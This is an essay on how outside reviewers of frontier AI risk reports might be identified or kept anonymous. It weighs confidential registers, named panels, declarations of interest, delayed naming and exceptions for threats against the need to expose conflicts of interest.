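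Brundage and colleagues propose public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes. They argue that to interpret an assessment's results, readers need to know who performed it, when, why and how. They write that developers sometimes don't even disclose which outside evaluator they used. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard summary of an evaluation's context, including the auditor's identity, and finds that most existing reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds and conflicts of interest.

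Evaluators have begun to write their own rules on conflicts of interest. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence, and forbids payment that depends on the results. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of an assessment. It says in every public report whether it received funding, and it also discloses other potential conflicts relevant to the assessment. According to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally asks developers to pay a market rate and excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from that developer's evaluation. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it could not resolve.

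These promises are useful, but readers rarely see them applied. If Apollo takes someone off an evaluation because of a conflict, outsiders don't learn that there was one. If METR reports no unresolved conflict, outsiders can't tell whether there was none or METR missed one.

Secrecy inside an evaluator can further weaken checks on a reviewer's independence. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, so a colleague who knew that one of them was dating someone at that developer would have no reason to mention it.

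An organisation's name can still reveal ties that no individual reviewer has. SecureBio's work on detecting outbreaks has received money from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI and has almost the same board as OpenAI, though SecureBio's detection and AI teams have separate leaders and budgets. Readers of SecureBio's assessment of an OpenAI model can take this funding into account without knowing who wrote the assessment.

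Developers could also confirm what evaluators say about themselves. In a survey for its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute asked nine companies to describe each outside evaluator's financial, governance and commercial ties to them. Five returned the survey.

### A confidential register

A public body can hold names that it doesn't publish, as Britain's companies register does. Since 2016, British companies have had to report who controls them, and Companies House, the government registrar, puts most of this information online. People at serious risk of violence or intimidation because of the company's activities can apply to keep their details off the public register. Companies House still holds those details, and the police can obtain them.

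A regulator could do the same for reviewers of frontier AI. It would hold their names and declarations, check them against shareholdings and employment records, and tell the public only that everyone on the team had passed. The reviewers would be safer from strangers, and someone other than the developer would have looked for conflicts of interest.

A register is reliable only if someone checks its entries. For most of its history, Companies House accepted what people sent in. In 2018 the government prosecuted a man who had registered a company with Vince Cable, then business secretary, as a director without his knowledge. The man had done it to show how easy it was to register false information. Compulsory identity checks began only in November 2025. Someone who knows the facts may spot an error in the public part of a register, but outsiders could not check a confidential register of AI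 reviewers in this way. The regulator could partly make up for this by publishing totals, such as how many reviewers it had investigated in a year and how many it had rejected.

### A named panel with unattributed verdicts

The Future of Life Institute uses a different compromise for its index. In the Summer 2026 edition, it published short biographies of seven experts chosen for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They graded nine companies in up to six domains, each expert covering those that suited them. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential. It also quoted critical remarks from the panel without saying who made them.

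Readers can therefore look up everyone involved, but a company that gets an F can't tell who gave it. Averaging also limits the effect of one biased grader. If all seven experts grade a company in a domain and one gives an F (0 points) instead of a C (2 points), the average falls by about 0.3, roughly the gap between a B+ and a B. If only three experts grade the domain, it falls by about 0.7.

But readers who find a possible conflict can't tell what it affected. One panellist founded and leads Encode, whose general counsel received subpoenas from OpenAI in 2025. That isn't a financial interest, and OpenAI still ranked second of the nine companies. Readers can't find out which domains this panellist graded or what grades they gave.

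The method is also harder to use for safety cases, because an institute can average seven grades but not three opinions about whether an argument is sound. The reviewers have to agree on a text or publish their disagreement, and the developer's staff, who have discussed the evidence with them for weeks, will often recognise who held which view.

### Published declarations of interest

The EU's AI Act provides for a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts to advise the European Commission's AI Office on general-purpose AI. The panel can warn the office that a model may pose a serious risk. Its members must be independent of AI providers, and each must make a public declaration of interests. Readers therefore don't have to investigate the experts themselves, and they can learn of interests that a search of someone's career would miss, such as a consulting fee.

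The Commission can also appoint members of the panel to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Act doesn't require it to announce which expert evaluated which model. If the Commission doesn't announce this, readers won't be able to tell which of the 60 declarations to check for a given model.

Declarations also depend on the reviewer's honesty. In 2018 journalists found that José Baselga, the chief medical officer of a New York cancer centre, had failed to disclose payments from drug companies in dozens of papers. Baselga resigned within days. The journalists could check the disclosures because the papers carried Baselga's name and a US government database lists what drug companies pay doctors. AI developers don't have to publicly report their payments to outside experts. Until they do, a false declaration will be hard to catch even if the reviewer is named. A law requiring developers to publish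 these payments might help readers more than one requiring reviewers to sign.

### Naming after a delay

Keeping names secret until the verdict is final protects reviewers during the period when the leak at the machine-learning conference ICLR did the most harm. The scientific publisher Frontiers has long hidden reviewers' names from authors during the review and printed them on accepted articles.

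In February 2024, a Frontiers journal published a paper with an AI-generated, nonsensically labeled picture of a rat with enormous genitals. A reporter could ask one of the reviewers about it because the article named them. The reviewer replied that they had considered only the science and that the pictures were the publisher's responsibility. This was a poor answer, but an anonymous reviewer would not have had to answer at all. Frontiers soon retracted the paper.

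Frontiers does not name reviewers who recommended rejection. A similar rule in AI would name only the reviewers who wrote reassuring reviews. The evaluator and the developer should therefore agree on whether and when to publish the names before anyone knows the verdict.

The US Federal Reserve waits about five years to publish full transcripts of its interest-rate committee's meetings. It publishes minutes after three weeks, but these mostly don't say who held which view. Until 1993, most members didn't know that verbatim records of their meetings survived. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) compares meetings before and after members learned that the public would eventually read their words. Less experienced members seem to have prepared more thoroughly afterwards but also conformed more, and the study suggests that the better preparation had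 the larger effect.

So even a distant prospect of being named can change how people work. But a small AI evaluator is less certain than the Federal Reserve to exist in five years, and if it alone holds the names, they could be lost when it closes. A regulator or an archive would have to keep a copy.

### Naming by default, with an exception for threats

British law requires audit reports to name the auditor unless doing so would put someone in danger. In 1999, activists began a campaign to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a British company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals. They also targeted the firms that did business with it, and in 2003 its auditor, Deloitte & Touche, resigned. British audit reports did not yet have to name a partner, but naming only the firm did not protect Deloitte from the campaign.

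When Parliament required lead partners to sign audit reports, it added an exception. Under section 506 of the Companies Act 2006, a company can leave both the firm's name and the partner's off the published report. The company must have reasonable grounds to think that publishing the names would create a serious risk of violence or intimidation, and it must pass a resolution and send the names to the government. Article 28 of the EU's audit directive allows a narrower exception, for an "imminent and significant threat" to someone's personal security, and also requires that the authorities know who signed.

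This arrangement gives readers the name in ordinary cases and reserves secrecy for people who need it. But in Britain the company under audit decides whether to withhold the name. If AI law copied that rule, a developer could use a few angry messages as an excuse to hide the name of a reviewer whose background would embarrass it. A regulator would be a better judge, and it could hear from the reviewer directly.

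A reviewer may receive no threats until the review appears, and their name can't be made secret again after that. A rule that requires an imminent threat would often protect reviewers too late, so the regulator would have to consider what had happened to people who published similar findings. Neither exception covers a reviewer whose only fear is that a developer will stop offering them work.

### One biological review under six arrangements

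Suppose three people from a nonprofit review the biological section of a developer's risk report, and the developer has redacted most of the evidence from the public version. One is a virologist who owns no shares in the developer but earned a fee from it last year for testing whether an earlier model could help design a pathogen. Another is an AI specialist who worked for the developer until eighteen months ago and has since sold all their shares. The third is a biosecurity analyst who has no ties to the developer but has received death threats over past work on pandemics. The developer has decided that neither the fee nor the old job is a conflict of interest.

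The virologist's position is realistic. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment based only on public evidence, points out that Anthropic's expert tests for chemical and biological weapons may have involved fewer than ten experts. In a field this small, a developer may already have paid many of the people qualified to review it.

| Arrangement | The public knows | The developer knows | A regulator knows |
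|---|---|---|---|
| Only the organisation named | The nonprofit's record and funding | All three names and both ties | What the public knows, unless it asks |
| Confidential register | That three people passed a check | The same | All three names and any ties it finds |
| Named panel, unattributed verdicts | Three names, but not who thought what | The same, and perhaps who thought what | What the public knows |
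| Published declarations | Three names and the ties they declare | The same | What the public knows, plus anything it verifies |
| Naming after a delay | No names until the agreed date | The same | All three names, if it keeps them for release |
| Naming with an exception for threats | Two names, and that the third person is at risk | The same | All three names and the evidence of the threat |

When only the organisation is named, only the developer is certain to know about both ties, and it gains from a lenient review. The nonprofit may know about them if it asked. With a confidential register, a regulator could overrule the developer and remove the virologist, or decide that the fee was too small to matter.

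With only the reviewers' names, readers could easily find the AI specialist's old job, but they probably couldn't find the virologist's fee unless the virologist had declared it.

Suppose that two of the three reviewers accept the developer's conclusion and the third thinks the evidence is too weak. With a named panel and good declarations, readers would learn that the panel had split and that two of its members had ties to the developer. They would wonder whether those two were the ones who accepted the conclusion. The panel's rules would prevent anyone from telling them, and if the virologist had been the critic, the suspicion would be unfair to the whole team.

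The analyst would benefit most from the exception for threats, but only if the nonprofit didn't reveal the name in other ways, such as by listing only one biosecurity analyst on its website. Other people in the field may not mind being named. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks read Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse before its release and commented by name on its biological findings, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

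The nonprofit could also publish the reviewers' ties to the developer without their names. Its review could state that one of the three had earned a fee from the developer in the past year, that another was a former employee, and which of them had accepted the conclusion. Readers would then know most of what they need to judge the reviewers' disagreement. The virologist would lose some privacy, because people in the field could narrow it down to the few experts who had done such testing, but the analyst, who had nothing to declare, would stay anonymous.
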